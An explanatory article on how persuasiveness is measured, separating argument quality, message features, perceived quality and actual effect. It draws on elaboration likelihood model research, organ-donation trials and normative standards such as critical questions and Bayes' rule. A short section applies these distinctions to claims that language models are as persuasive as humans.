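# Measuring Persuasiveness by Argument Quality, Perceived Quality and Actual Effect

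## What does it mean to call a message persuasive?

Persuasion is the attempt to change what people believe, feel or do by communicating with them, without force or payment. Large-scale experiments on it go back to the Second World War, when the psychologist Carl Hovland and others measured how propaganda affected American soldiers. Researchers in psychology, communication and marketing now test appeals to stop smoking, vote, give blood or buy a product. Most of these experiments use a short message that recommends something, usually to help decide which of several drafts to send.

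People use the word "persuasive" for different properties, any of which a message can have without the others. Someone who calls a speech persuasive may mean that its reasons were good, that listeners admired it, or that they changed their views.

### Four things to keep apart

**Argument quality** is how well the reasons support the claim, judged by criteria fixed in advance. A critic applies the criteria, so the judgment doesn't depend on how any audience reacts and can be made before the public reads the text. For example, public campaigns usually rely on the argument from consequences, which recommends an action because of what it will lead to. Hornikx, Weerman and Hoeken (2022), in *An exploratory test of an intuitive evaluation method of perceived argument strength*, give the two standard criteria for this argument, that the consequence should be desirable and that it should be likely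 to follow. One of their examples is a proposal to subsidise eco-friendly washing machines because they cut water bills. The argument is better if a parliamentary research committee makes the forecast than if a company that makes washing machines does.

**Message features** are properties of the text that an analyst can identify without asking anyone how they reacted, such as its length, a cited source, an opening metaphor or a stated conclusion. O'Keefe (2003), in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, gives the example of a message written in a long and a short version, where the researcher's word counts are still correct even if readers don't notice the difference in length.

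Researchers often define a type of message by the reaction it produces. They call a message a "strong fear appeal" if it frightens people, and "vivid" if readers find it vivid. O'Keefe objects that writers can't use the results, because learning that frightening messages persuade doesn't tell them what to put in one. O'Keefe's examples include an experiment on organ-donor cards in which some messages contained a cue meant to arouse empathy. The published analysis related readers' empathy to their attitudes but didn't report whether the cue had any effect, so it offered little help to anyone drafting an appeal. The elaboration likelihood model, the theory behind much of the research on strong and weak arguments, also defines a strong argument by the reactions it evokes.

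**Perceived quality** is how an audience rates a message. Raters may score how believable, convincing and important its arguments are (perceived argument strength), or how effective the whole message is or would be (perceived message effectiveness).

**Actual effect** is the change in belief, attitude, intention or behaviour that a message causes, measured against a comparison group in a randomised experiment. Much of the literature calls this effect actual message effectiveness.

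In an experiment by Hornikx and colleagues, argument quality affected how people rated arguments but had little measurable effect on their agreement with the proposals. The researchers wrote arguments for 24 policy proposals, each in four versions that made the promised consequence more or less desirable and more or less probable. The 121 participants, recruited in a Dutch city centre, said how far they agreed with some proposals after reading arguments for them, and rated the arguments for others. On a seven-point scale, arguments with better support for the probability of the consequence received an average rating of 4.27, against 3.95 for the rest. Average agreement ranged from 4.80 to 4.92 across the four versions, a spread well within chance.

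Yet across the whole set, arguments with higher ratings did tend to belong to proposals that people accepted more. Some proposals may have been popular enough to get agreement, and generous ratings for their arguments, regardless of how good the arguments were. The null result on agreement is weak evidence by itself. The researchers calculated the averages for the four versions from the agreement scores for individual arguments, and each of those scores came from only about five people. The differences in wording were also slight, and earlier experiments had found that better arguments do raise agreement. But a researcher who had collected only the ratings would have reported that the better arguments were more persuasive.

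### Two letters about organ donation

The following example and its numbers are invented. A health service has two drafts of a letter that asks people to join the organ donor register. Letter A gives the number of patients who died waiting last year, with a source, explains how many people one donor can help, and addresses the worry that doctors try less hard to save registered donors. Letter B tells the story of Maya, aged nine, who waited seven months for a heart, and of the night the hospital rang. Both end with the same request. The service evaluates the letters in four ways.

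| Measure | Who supplies the evidence | Letter A (evidence) | Letter B (story) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument quality | Critics with a checklist | 8 out of 10 | 3 out of 10 |
| Message features | An analyst of the text | 4 cited sources, no named patient | No cited sources, 1 named patient |
| Perceived quality | 300 readers, scale of 1 to 7 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Actual effect | 30,000 people, 10,000 per letter, including a control letter with only the request | 2.8% register (control: 2.0%) | 2.9% register (control: 2.0%) |

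The critics rated A much higher. The service can conclude from this that A gives readers better reasons to register, but not that A will bring in more donors. The quality of the reasons matters if the service cares whether it is informing people or merely moving them.

The analyst's counts can rank the letters only after somebody picks a feature to compare. A ranks first if the feature is cited sources, and B ranks first if it is named patients. The counts also describe exactly what the service sent, so others can write similar letters and test them. But a single pair of letters cannot isolate the effect of one feature, because A and B differ in dozens of ways. Even if B won by a wide margin, that would not show that stories persuade better than statistics.

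Readers prefer letter B, but their ratings can be used to forecast registrations only if someone has shown that such ratings predict them.

In the experiment, each letter beat the bare request by 0.8 or 0.9 percentage points. With 10,000 people in each group, chance could easily produce the 0.1-point gap between A and B. So both letters persuaded some people, but the service has no good reason to think that one persuades more than the other.

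Experiments comparing stories with statistics in organ donation messages have had mixed results, partly because they measured different things. In 1998 Kopfman, Smith, Ah Yun and Hodges found that statistical messages scored better on readers' thoughts and ratings, while stories scored better on their emotions. *Reactions to narrative and statistical written messages promoting organ donation* (2006) repeated that experiment with 412 students, correcting for the order of the messages and a problem in the analysis, but did not reproduce the findings. Weber and Martin, in *Creating Persuasive Messages Advocating Organ Donation*, had people read a message before asking them to sign a donor card, and found stories more effective than statistics.

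### What can change

An experimenter has to choose whether to measure a change in belief, attitude, intention or behaviour. A belief is something a person takes to be true, for example that one donor can help several patients. BCcampus' *Attitudes, Behavior, and Persuasion* defines an attitude as a "relatively enduring evaluation of something"; being in favour of donation is an example. An intention is a readiness to act, such as planning to register this week. Behaviour is what the person actually does, such as completing the registration form.

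People's attitudes and behavior can differ widely. *Theory Content, Question-Behavior Effects, or Form of Delivery Effects*, a report on two organ donation trials, states that 95% of Americans support donation but 54% have signed up. A letter that improved attitudes could win over very few people, since almost everyone already supports donation, but one that got existing supporters to fill in the form could add many donors.

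Intentions are closer to action, but behaviour still changes less than intentions do. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing intentions. On a standardised scale explained below, an average change of 0.66 in intention led to a change of 0.36 in behaviour. This gap may matter less when choosing between drafts. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared effects within 317 studies and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. If effects shrink by about the same proportion for every message, the ranking of the drafts stays the same. A survey of intentions can therefore be a reasonable way to choose a letter, even though it is a poor way to predict how many people will register.

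### Random assignment and the control group

Suppose the health service put letter A on its website and found that people who read it registered more often than people who didn't. That would prove little, because people who choose to read about organ donation already differ from those who don't. Comparing registrations before and after the letter could also mislead, because a television campaign might have started the same week. Random assignment addresses both problems, because the groups differ only by chance in everything except the message they get and are compared over the same weeks. The registration rate in the control group, which gets no message or a neutral one, is an estimate of what would have happened anyway.

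*Effect of persuasive messages on National Health Service Organ Donor Registrations* (Sallis, Harper and Sanders, 2018) reports a real trial of this sort. In June and July 2013, 1,085,322 people who had just renewed their road tax or applied for a driving licence on a British government website saw one of eight pages inviting them to join the organ donor register. The control page carried only the invitation, and 2.3% of the people who saw it signed up. The best page, which also asked readers whether they would accept a transplant if they needed one and, if so, asked them to help others, had a sign-up rate of 3.1%. A page with a sentence saying that thousands of people who saw it registered every day had a rate of 2.8%. When the same sentence appeared with a photograph of smiling people, the rate was 2.1%, significantly below the control page. Without a control group, the service could have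 used the photograph and counted every sign-up as a success, not knowing that the invitation alone would have drawn more.

The website assigned visitors to pages in turn (first visitor to page one, second to page two), although an earlier government report on the trial, *Applying Behavioural Insights to Organ Donation*, describes the assignment as random. The difference is unlikely to matter, because the site had thousands of visitors a day and they didn't know they were in a trial. The choice of control matters more, because everyone in the trial received an invitation. The 2.3% therefore already includes the effect of being asked, and the trial measured what an extra sentence or picture added.

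The photograph page also shows how easily an analyst can lose the benefit of random assignment. Among people who clicked through to the form, those who came from that page were more likely to finish it than those from the control page. This could happen without the photograph making anyone more determined, because fewer people clicked through from that page and those who did may have been the keenest. Since visitors chose whether to click, a comparison of only those who did is no longer randomized.

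Many experiments have no control group and only compare two versions of a message, so they measure relative persuasiveness. Such an experiment can find no difference between two messages that are both very effective. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, warn that readers often mistake a small difference between two messages for evidence that neither works.

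### How big is the effect?

For a yes-or-no outcome such as registering, the simplest measure is the difference in percentage points. In the British trial, the best page's registration rate was a little under one point higher than the control page's. The same result can be correctly described as about 38% higher odds of registering or as 1,171 extra registrations in four weeks, but the three descriptions leave very different impressions.

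Attitude scales have no natural unit, so researchers standardise the differences they measure. The effect size *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If people who received a letter average 5.2 on an attitude scale, the control group averages 4.9 and the standard deviation is 1.5, then *d* is 0.20. If scores are bell-shaped, about 58% of the people who received the letter would score above the control average, compared with 50% if the letter had no effect.

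The other common index is *r*, the correlation between which message people received and how they responded. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relationship. For two groups of equal size, the conversion is

*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²)

so that *r* = 0.10 gives 0.20 / √0.99, or about *d* = 0.20. With unequal groups the 2 changes, as the formula in R Documentation's *d_to_r*, a manual page for statistical software, makes clear. The value of 0.10 is worth remembering, because the typical difference between two forms of a message in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review was about that size.

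Standardised figures need care when the behaviour is rare. Converting the odds from the British trial gives a *d* of about 0.18 for the best page. Correlating page with sign-up from the same data gives an *r* of only about 0.03, which the formula turns into a *d* of about 0.05. The correlation is low because few people registered on either page, and in such cases the percentages are safer to quote.

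### Why this matters for language models

A language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, can write any number of letters like A and B. After a test of such a program, the headline "The model is as persuasive as a human" could rest on any of the four measures. Critics may have given the model's arguments and the human ones similar marks. An analyst may have found as many statistics and cited sources in both, without checking whether the sources exist. Paid raters may have scored them equally convincing. Or, in an experiment, the two sets of arguments may have shifted their readers' attitudes by the same amount relative to a control group.

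The right measure depends on what the reader is concerned about. Someone worried about mass manipulation needs an experiment that measures actual effect, because a model could change votes with bad arguments that nobody admires. Someone who wants a model to help people reason also needs critics to judge the arguments, since an experiment can show that people changed their minds without showing that they had good reason to.

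Even a proper experiment doesn't settle what "human" means, because a professional campaigner and a volunteer with ten minutes to spare set very different standards. And "as persuasive as" may mean only that the study was too small to find a difference. In the invented trial, letters A and B had the same measured effect, but with 10,000 people per group, the margin of error on the difference between them was nearly half a percentage point either way, about half the effect of either letter.

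## How did persuasion research define a strong argument?

Since the 1980s, many persuasion researchers have counted an argument as strong if it makes people think favourable thoughts about whatever it recommends. They took this definition from the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of attitude change by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. The definition let them write strong and weak messages for experiments without deciding what makes an argument good.

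### Two routes to persuasion

By the 1970s, experiments on persuasion had produced many conflicting results. Petty and Cacioppo (1986) recall in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* that nearly every factor researchers had studied increased persuasion in some situations, reduced it in others and sometimes made no difference. Even attributing a message to an expert could make it less persuasive. Petty and Cacioppo argued that the effect of such factors depends on how hard people are thinking.

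Petty and Cacioppo call this thinking *elaboration* and define it as the extent to which a person scrutinises the arguments for a proposal. In their example, the Secretary of the Treasury argues for tax reform. One person might go to the library, consult tax attorneys and work out their own taxes under the new system. Another might support the plan because the Secretary seems credible, or reject it because they oppose any tax increase. In their terms, people take the central route when they change their minds by weighing the arguments, and the peripheral route when they respond to a simple cue, such as an expert or attractive speaker. Elaboration is a matter of degree, so a person can do some of each.

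How much people elaborate depends on their motivation and ability. They are more motivated when the topic affects them personally, and some people enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Prior knowledge makes them more able to assess the arguments, and distraction makes them less able. Motivation isn't enough without ability. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* gives the example of jurors who want to reach the right verdict but can't follow the technical testimony, so they judge the expert witness by credentials or confidence.

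The model's central prediction is that argument strength matters more, and cues matter less, as elaboration rises. Petty and Cacioppo also expect attitudes formed by the central route to last longer, resist opposing messages more and predict behaviour better. To test the central prediction, an experimenter needs two messages that recommend the same thing, one with strong arguments and one with weak ones.

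### How to make a strong message

Petty and Cacioppo's procedure, which O'Keefe summarises, begins with a pool of arguments for a single proposal. One group of people rates how persuasive each argument is. The researcher puts the highest-rated arguments into one message and the lowest-rated into another, then gives the messages to a second group. In a technique called thought listing, this group writes down whatever comes to mind, and the researcher sorts the thoughts into favourable, unfavourable and neutral. A message is strong if most of the thoughts about it are favourable and weak if most are unfavourable.

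In an invented example, readers of one message list 120 thoughts: 70 favourable, 30 unfavourable and 20 neutral. A common index subtracts the unfavourable thoughts from the favourable ones and divides by the total, which gives (70 − 30) / 120, or 0.33. Readers of a second message list 25 favourable, 75 unfavourable and 20 neutral thoughts, for an index of −0.42, so the researcher classifies the first message as strong and the second as weak.

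No one has to check whether the evidence is sound. A false statistic will make a message strong if it impresses the second group. The label also depends on who is in that group, because a promise of higher starting salaries might appeal to students but not to pensioners. Petty and Cacioppo called the difference between their messages "argument quality", but they defined it by an audience's reactions rather than by criteria fixed in advance. Some researchers have skipped the thought listing and relied on participants' ratings of the arguments; O'Keefe cites five such studies.

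The best-known materials made in this way are eighteen short arguments for requiring university students to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before they graduate. Nine are strong and nine are weak or very weak. One of the strong arguments describes a five-year study of such exams at Duke University by the "National Scholarship Achievement Board". In this description, the average grades of Duke's undergraduates rose by 31% after the exam was introduced, compared with 8% at similar universities without one. The conclusion is that the exam makes students work harder and staff teach better, and that other universities could expect the same benefits. Another strong argument is that the exam would lead to higher starting salaries. The weak arguments include the claims that the exam would make students more anxious and that it would bring more support from parents.

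Most readers will find the Duke argument better than the one about anxiety. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) judged all eighteen arguments by criteria from argumentation theory and also found the Duke argument better. But grades at Duke might have risen because staff marked more generously. Under Petty and Cacioppo's procedure, an objection like this counts against an argument only if pretest participants think of it.

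The strong and weak arguments also differ in several ways at once. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, objected that the materials mix up how desirable a promised consequence is with how probable it is. Higher salaries are more attractive than anxiety, and the evidence for each is different, so researchers can't tell from comparing the two messages which difference persuaded people.

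### The exam experiment

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, used these materials to test the model on 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri. The students believed they were rating the broadcast quality of recorded policy statements for the university's new chancellor. Each heard one recording in favour of the exam, and the same man read all the recordings.

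The researchers varied three things. They told half the students that the policy changes would take effect the following year, and the other half that they would do so in ten years, when none of the students would have to sit the exam. They attributed the statement either to a class at a local high school or to the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, led by a Princeton professor. The statement contained either eight strong arguments, which relied on statistics and other data, or eight weak ones, which relied on quotations, opinions and examples. One weak argument was that a friend of the author's had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. The strong and weak versions were the same length.

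Afterwards the students rated how good or bad they thought the exam was and how much they agreed with requiring it. The researchers standardised the answers, so one point is roughly one standard deviation, and a higher score means more support. The averages were as follows.

| Arguments and source | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, Carnegie Commission | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong, high-school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
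| Weak, Carnegie Commission | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak, high-school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

For students who might have to take the exam, the strong arguments produced scores about 1.1 points higher on average than the weak ones, while the source made a difference of only about 0.1. When the exam was ten years away, the gap between strong and weak arguments shrank to about 0.3 points and the gap between sources grew to about 0.7, as the model predicts. The evidence is firmer for the arguments than for the source, because the change in the source's effect only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

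The gap between the messages includes any effect of the weak message as well as the strong one. A control group of 18 students who heard no recording had an average score of −0.18, so part of the gap may have come from weak arguments that put students off. Only two of the eight groups supported the exam significantly more than the control group did, and both had heard strong arguments for an exam that might affect them. This comparison is uncertain because the researchers recruited the control group about two years after the main experiment, when the journal's reviewers suggested it.

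Students recalled more of the strong arguments than of the weak ones, 4.2 against 3.2 on average. But those who recalled more were no more likely to agree with the message, so Petty and colleagues could rule out better memory as the reason strong arguments work.

The researchers did not measure how much the students thought about the arguments, and the results may have other explanations. In 1999 Kruglanski and Thompson pointed out that the arguments in such experiments tend to be long and the cues short. The Missouri students heard eight developed arguments but could take in who had written them in a moment. Those with little at stake may have used whatever information took the least effort. On this view, people reason about arguments and cues in the same way, and differ only in how much difficult material they are willing to work through. Simply Psychology reports a result that supports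 this view. When the information about an expert runs to several pages, it influences only people who are thinking hard, just as arguments do. The exam experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because it had no long description of the source and no short version of the arguments.

### Is the prediction true by definition?

In 1990 O'Keefe raised a more basic objection, which *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* quotes at length. Strong arguments are by definition the ones that persuade better when people think hard about them, so reporting that they work better on people who think hard is, O'Keefe wrote, rather like saying "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried." If strong arguments did no better than weak ones in an experiment where people thought hard, researchers would conclude that the arguments were not really strong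 or that the participants were not really thinking, rather than that the model was wrong.

The comparison is slightly unfair because the definition is about the thoughts people have when a researcher tells them to think, while the experiments measure the attitudes of other people who were not told to. A student could think well of the Duke study and still oppose the exam for fear of failing it. But a researcher who adjusts two messages until they produce opposite thoughts has made it very likely that they will also produce different attitudes, so finding that difference adds little to what the pretest showed.

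The rest of the prediction could easily have been false. The definition of a strong argument doesn't imply that its advantage will shrink when the exam is ten years away, since strong arguments might impress inattentive people just as much. Nor does it imply anything about the influence of the Carnegie Commission. Petty and colleagues varied the exam's relevance by changing a date, without using anyone's reactions, so their experiment was a real test of whether relevance matters.

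In 2015 Carpenter published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier experiments, testing the prediction that argument strength matters more when people think more. According to Simply Psychology, it covered 134 effects and broadly confirmed the prediction, so the 1981 result is unlikely to have been a fluke. But if those experiments chose their strong arguments by pretest, combining their results still doesn't show what the strong arguments had in common.

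Researchers can also reintroduce the circularity when they measure thinking. They seldom measure elaboration directly, as Simply Psychology notes, and often infer it from the results. If strong arguments do much better than weak ones, they conclude that people were thinking hard. No result can then contradict the claim that hard thinking increases the advantage of strong arguments. In the exam experiment, students who heard that the changes would come the next year rated the exam as more likely to arrive during their time at university, averaging 5.5 on an 11-point scale against 2.7 for the others. This confirms that they had noticed the date, but not that they thought harder because of it. To show that, the researchers would have needed a separate measure, such as the number of thoughts that students listed about the arguments.

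### What a writer can learn from the experiments

Even if the prediction is correct and not circular, it doesn't help anyone write a strong argument, for the same reason that research on "strong" fear appeals doesn't help anyone write a frightening message. O'Keefe's 2003 article traces this problem to a confusion between three classes of research claim. The examples in the table apply these classes to the exam.

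| Claim | Example | What the researcher compares | What a writer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state of mind goes with persuasion | Students who believe the exam would raise grades support it more | Belief and support, whichever message a student heard | Which belief to aim for, but not how to produce it |
| A message feature affects persuasion | Naming the source of the grade figures increases support | Support after a version that names the source and one that doesn't | Whether to name the source |
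| A message feature affects persuasion through a state of mind | Naming the source makes students believe the figures, and so increases support | The effect of each version on belief and on support, and the link between belief and support | Whether to name the source, and why it helps |

If a strong argument is defined as one that evokes favourable thoughts, a study of strong and weak arguments tests whether messages that evoke favourable thoughts also change attitudes. The finding is about people's thoughts, and the features of the text that produced them remain unknown.

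Experimenters often try to confirm that their messages differed as intended by asking participants about them, which is called a manipulation check. In the exam experiment, students rated the quality of the strong arguments 8.9 out of 11 on average and the weak ones 4.5, and Petty and colleagues took this as evidence that the manipulation had worked. O'Keefe argues that such ratings can't serve as a check on the message, just as readers' impressions of a message's length can't show that someone miscounted its words.

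According to O'Keefe, the ratings instead measure what psychologists call a mediating state, a state of mind that may explain how the message worked. A researcher who sees the ratings this way will want to know whether people who gave higher ratings were also more persuaded. O'Keefe found that many researchers had collected the data to answer such questions but never did so. Studies of guilt appeals commonly reported whether a message made people feel guilty and whether it persuaded them, but not whether those who felt guiltier were more persuaded. O'Keefe suspects that researchers' training was partly to blame, because the standard analysis of an experiment sorts everything into causes and effects and has no obvious place for a state that is both.

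The exam experiment shows what researchers can miss in this way. To check that they had varied the expertise of the source, Petty and colleagues asked the students how qualified the author was. The Carnegie Commission scored 6.8 out of 11 and the high-school class 5.7, so the check succeeded. But the strength of the arguments affected this rating much more, with the author scoring 7.6 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones. Perhaps the strong arguments persuaded people partly by making their author seem competent, which would make the distinction between the central and peripheral routes less clear. The article doesn't report how the ratings related to the students' attitudes. Even if it did, the answer would be uncertain, because the students rated the author and the arguments after giving their opinion of the exam, and those who already agreed may have given higher ratings.

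The practice has continued since O'Keefe criticized it. In one experiment in *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion*, participants rated how persuasive the arguments were on a nine-point scale, which the researchers call a manipulation check.

O'Keefe instead proposes defining messages by their features alone, but admits that the line between a text and its readers' responses is not sharp. For instance, the meaning of a message is hard to separate from how people understand it. This matters little for a word count or a named source, but more for argument quality, because a critic has to interpret an argument before judging it.

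### Argument strength as a measuring tool

Defenders of the model have answered the complaint that they never explained what makes an argument strong. Petty and Wegener wrote in 1999, in a passage that O'Keefe quotes, that the point of varying the arguments was "to gauge the extent of message processing". On this view, strong and weak arguments were a way to measure how much people were thinking, and the model was never meant as a theory of good arguments.

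Suppose that background noise makes people agree less with a message. The noise may have stopped them from thinking, or only put them in a bad mood. An experimenter can test these explanations by using both a strong and a weak version of the message. A bad mood should reduce agreement with both. Interference with thinking should reduce agreement with the strong version, by blocking favourable thoughts, and increase agreement with the weak one, by blocking objections. Simply Psychology reports that experiments on distraction, including one by Petty, Wells and Brock in 1976, found the second pattern. Petty, Cacioppo and Heesacker later found that rhetorical questions made people think more about a message when the topic didn't affect them, and disrupted their thinking when it did.

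Defining strong arguments by their effects makes sense for this purpose. The experimenter needs one message that people will like more as they think about it and another that they will like less, and pretests are a good way to find them. A large contrast between the two also makes the tool more sensitive, which may help explain why the weak arguments in this literature are often so poor. Hoeken, Hornikx and Linders (2020), in *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality*, examined the weak arguments in actual studies and found that some promised consequences that were irrelevant to the participants. Few real campaigners would argue for an exam by saying that it makes students anxious. So strong and weak messages in these experiments probably differ more than a good and a mediocre draft of a real appeal.

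The tool works only if people have to think about the arguments to notice the difference between the messages. Petty and colleagues criticised an experiment by Chaiken (1980) on this basis. Students who felt involved in the issue changed their opinions more after hearing six arguments than after two, while less involved students responded to how likable the speaker was. But six arguments might impress people who had not evaluated any of them. The exam materials are open to a similar criticism, since statistics might impress a student who had not considered what they prove. If this had mattered much, the strong message should also have had a clear advantage among students who faced no exam, but its advantage there was small and not statistically significant. With only about 18 students in each group, however, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

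O'Keefe responds to Petty and Wegener that the definition, whatever its purpose, still hinders understanding of why some arguments persuade. Their defense justifies using pretested messages to study when people think. It also means that these experiments can't show that good reasons persuade attentive people, even though a reader might naturally take the statement that "strong arguments" persuade them to mean this. Testing that requires someone to judge the arguments before any audience has reacted to them.

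## Can argument quality be judged without asking the audience?

A critic needs an independent standard to judge an argument without an audience. *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation* (Hahn, 2020) uses fallacies to show why a pretest can't supply one. Fallacies are bad arguments that convince people who don't look closely, so a pretest would class a successful fallacy as a strong argument.

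No standard for judging argument quality is generally accepted, as O'Keefe observed in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002). Researchers have developed three in enough detail to apply: a checklist of questions from argumentation theory, a formula from attitude research and a rule from probability theory.

### Critical questions

Argumentation theorists sort everyday arguments into schemes, or common patterns of reasoning, such as appealing to an expert or comparing two similar cases. According to Hahn, the literature lists more than sixty. Each scheme has its own critical questions about where arguments of that type tend to fail. Computer scientists have since written their own checklists for software to apply.

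For an argument from consequences, these questions reduce to the two criteria introduced earlier, whether the consequence is desirable and whether it is likely to follow. The claim that it is likely to follow usually depends on another argument, which belongs to a different scheme and has its own questions.

An experiment in *The Perceived And Actual Persuasiveness Of Different Types Of Inductive Arguments* (1998) shows how this works. Participants read a made-up newspaper article in which the mayor of Doetinchem, a Dutch town, wants to build a cultural centre and promises that it will make a profit within four years. In one version, the mayor cites a similar centre in Groningen that did so. This is an argument by analogy, so a critic asks how alike the two towns are. They are not very alike, because Groningen is much larger, has a university and lies in another part of the country. In another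 version, the mayor cites a study of 27 centres, in towns of various sizes across the Netherlands, which on average made a profit within four years. The critic asks whether there are enough cases and whether they are representative. In the last version, the mayor gives reasons to expect visitors, such as a fire that destroyed a popular cinema nearby. The critic looks for other causes that might make the centre succeed or fail.

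A critic can rank the study of 27 centres above the Groningen example without surveying anyone in Doetinchem. Ranking the causal argument is harder, because it depends on whether the mayor has left out anything important. A critic can use the checklist to find an argument's faults, but it has no rule for weighing them, and one serious fault can matter more than three small ones.

### Multiplying value by probability

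Attitude researchers have a formula that does weigh them. Areni and Lutz drew on the work of the psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen, who in 1975 described a person's attitude to an action as a sum over its expected consequences:

*A* = Σ(*b* × *e*)

Here *b* is how probable the person thinks a consequence is, from 0 to 1, and *e* is how good or bad it would be, on a scale that might run from −3 to +3. Σ means adding up the products for all the consequences.

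In an example with invented numbers, a student considering the comprehensive exam from the previous section values higher grades at +3 and anxiety at −2. After reading a careful study, the student thinks the exam has a 0.8 chance of raising grades, which contributes 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. With only an anecdote, the student might put that chance at 0.4, and the contribution would be 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. If the student who read the study also sees a 0.8 chance that the exam would cause anxiety, that contributes 0.8 × −2 = −1.6, and the total is 2.4 − 1.6 = 0.8, mildly in favour.

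An argument can be weak because it gives poor evidence that a proposal will have a good consequence, or because it gives good evidence that the proposal will have a bad one. The first kind gets a small positive score. The second gets a negative score, and better evidence makes it more negative. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* reports that some of the weak arguments in published experiments were of the second kind, and in effect argued against the proposal.

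Because the formula multiplies the probability of a consequence by its value, evidence matters more when the consequence is worth more. Raising the probability from 0.4 to 0.8 adds 1.2 if the consequence is worth 3, but only 0.4 if it is worth 1. The ratings that Hornikx and colleagues collected for their policy arguments roughly fit this pattern. When the evidence was good, arguments that promised a larger benefit scored 4.47 out of 7, compared with 4.06 for those that promised a smaller one. When the evidence was poor, the scores were almost the same, at 3.96 and 3.93.

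Fishbein and Ajzen meant the formula as a description, and both numbers in it come from the person whose attitude it explains. To use it as a standard, a critic has to replace the person's estimate of the probability with the one the evidence justifies, and the formula provides no way to find that estimate. Areni later complained that the approach offered little guidance on constructing arguments that would get an audience to accept the beliefs in question.

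### How far should the evidence move you?

Bayes' rule, a theorem about revising probabilities in the light of evidence, fills part of this gap. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, base a theory of argument strength on it. They treat an argument as a claim plus some evidence, and a strong argument as one that should change a reader's belief in the claim a lot. The simplest form of the rule uses odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

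new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 0.20 chance that the exam raises grades, so the odds are 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. The reader then hears about a favourable study, and thinks it had a 0.8 chance of appearing if the exam raises grades and a 0.2 chance if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, the new odds are 0.25 × 4 = 1, and the new probability is 0.50. If the study had been equally likely either way, the ratio would have been 1 and the reader's probability should have stayed at 0.20.

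Another reader starts from the same 0.20 but distrusts the board that published the study. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, show how to include such doubts. Say this reader thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the board is reliable, and that an unreliable board would report good results half the time whatever the truth. The chance of a favourable report is then

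- (1/3 × 0.8) + (2/3 × 0.5) = 0.6 if the exam works
- (1/3 × 0.2) + (2/3 × 0.5) = 0.4 if it doesn't

The likelihood ratio drops to 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and the reader's probability rises only to 0.27. Better evidence would hardly help, because even if a reliable board were never wrong, the ratio for this reader would be 2 and the probability would rise only to 0.33. A campaigner facing an audience like this should look for a more trusted source before a bigger study.

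The rule can also separate arguments that have the same form. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't" is a textbook fallacy. "This drug is safe, because fifty trials have found no side effects" has the same form but is reasonable. Fifty trials would probably have found a problem if there were one, so finding none is evidence that the drug is safe. If nobody had run any trials, a dangerous drug would be just as likely as a safe one to have no reported side effects.

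Hahn and colleagues tested whether people's judgements follow this logic. They gave 97 sixth-form students in South Wales short dialogues, including one in which a speaker says that a drug is safe because either one experiment or fifty found no side effects. The speaker's source is either the journal *Science* or a circular email. The students rated how convinced the listener should be. More evidence and a better source each raised the ratings, and together they raised them by more than the sum of their separate effects. This supports the Bayesian account only loosely, because Bayes' rule allows the combined effect to be larger or smaller than that sum, depending on how convincing the argument is overall. The students were also judging what ought to convince somebody else, which may differ from what would have convinced them.

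Hahn defends this standard partly by pointing out that people who break the laws of probability can accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.6 to the exam raising grades and also 0.6 to its not raising them. They would then consider 60p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if grades rise, and for another that pays £1 if they don't. Buying both costs £1.20 and returns £1 whatever happens. Hahn also cites proofs that, on a common measure of forecasting error, following Bayes' rule keeps people's beliefs as accurate as possible across all the possibilities they consider.

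These arguments show only that a reasoner's beliefs should be consistent with one another. As Hahn acknowledges, a critic can't learn from logic or probability theory whether the premises are true. The rule can't establish whether grades at Duke rose, and someone still has to justify the figures of 0.8 and 0.2.

It is also a standard for beliefs, so it covers only half of an argument from consequences. A critic can use it to find the probability, then put that into the sum. The study raises the contribution of higher grades from 0.20 × 3 = 0.6 to 0.50 × 3 = 1.5 for the trusting reader, and to about 0.8 for the distrustful one.

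### Readers and critics on the exam arguments

Areni and Lutz had participants judge how desirable each consequence in the exam arguments was ("argument valence") and how probable it was ("argument strength"). Participants saw Petty and Cacioppo's strong and weak arguments as differing in desirability but not in probability. Areni and Lutz concluded that the original experiments had varied only how attractive the promised consequences were.

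Two judges, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, reached a different conclusion after assessing all eighteen arguments. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments*, by van Enschot-van Dijk, Hustinx and Hoeken, describes their method. They identified the schemes in each argument, answered the critical questions for each scheme, and scored every answer as favourable, unfavourable or neutral. The table gives the results as percentages of all answers.

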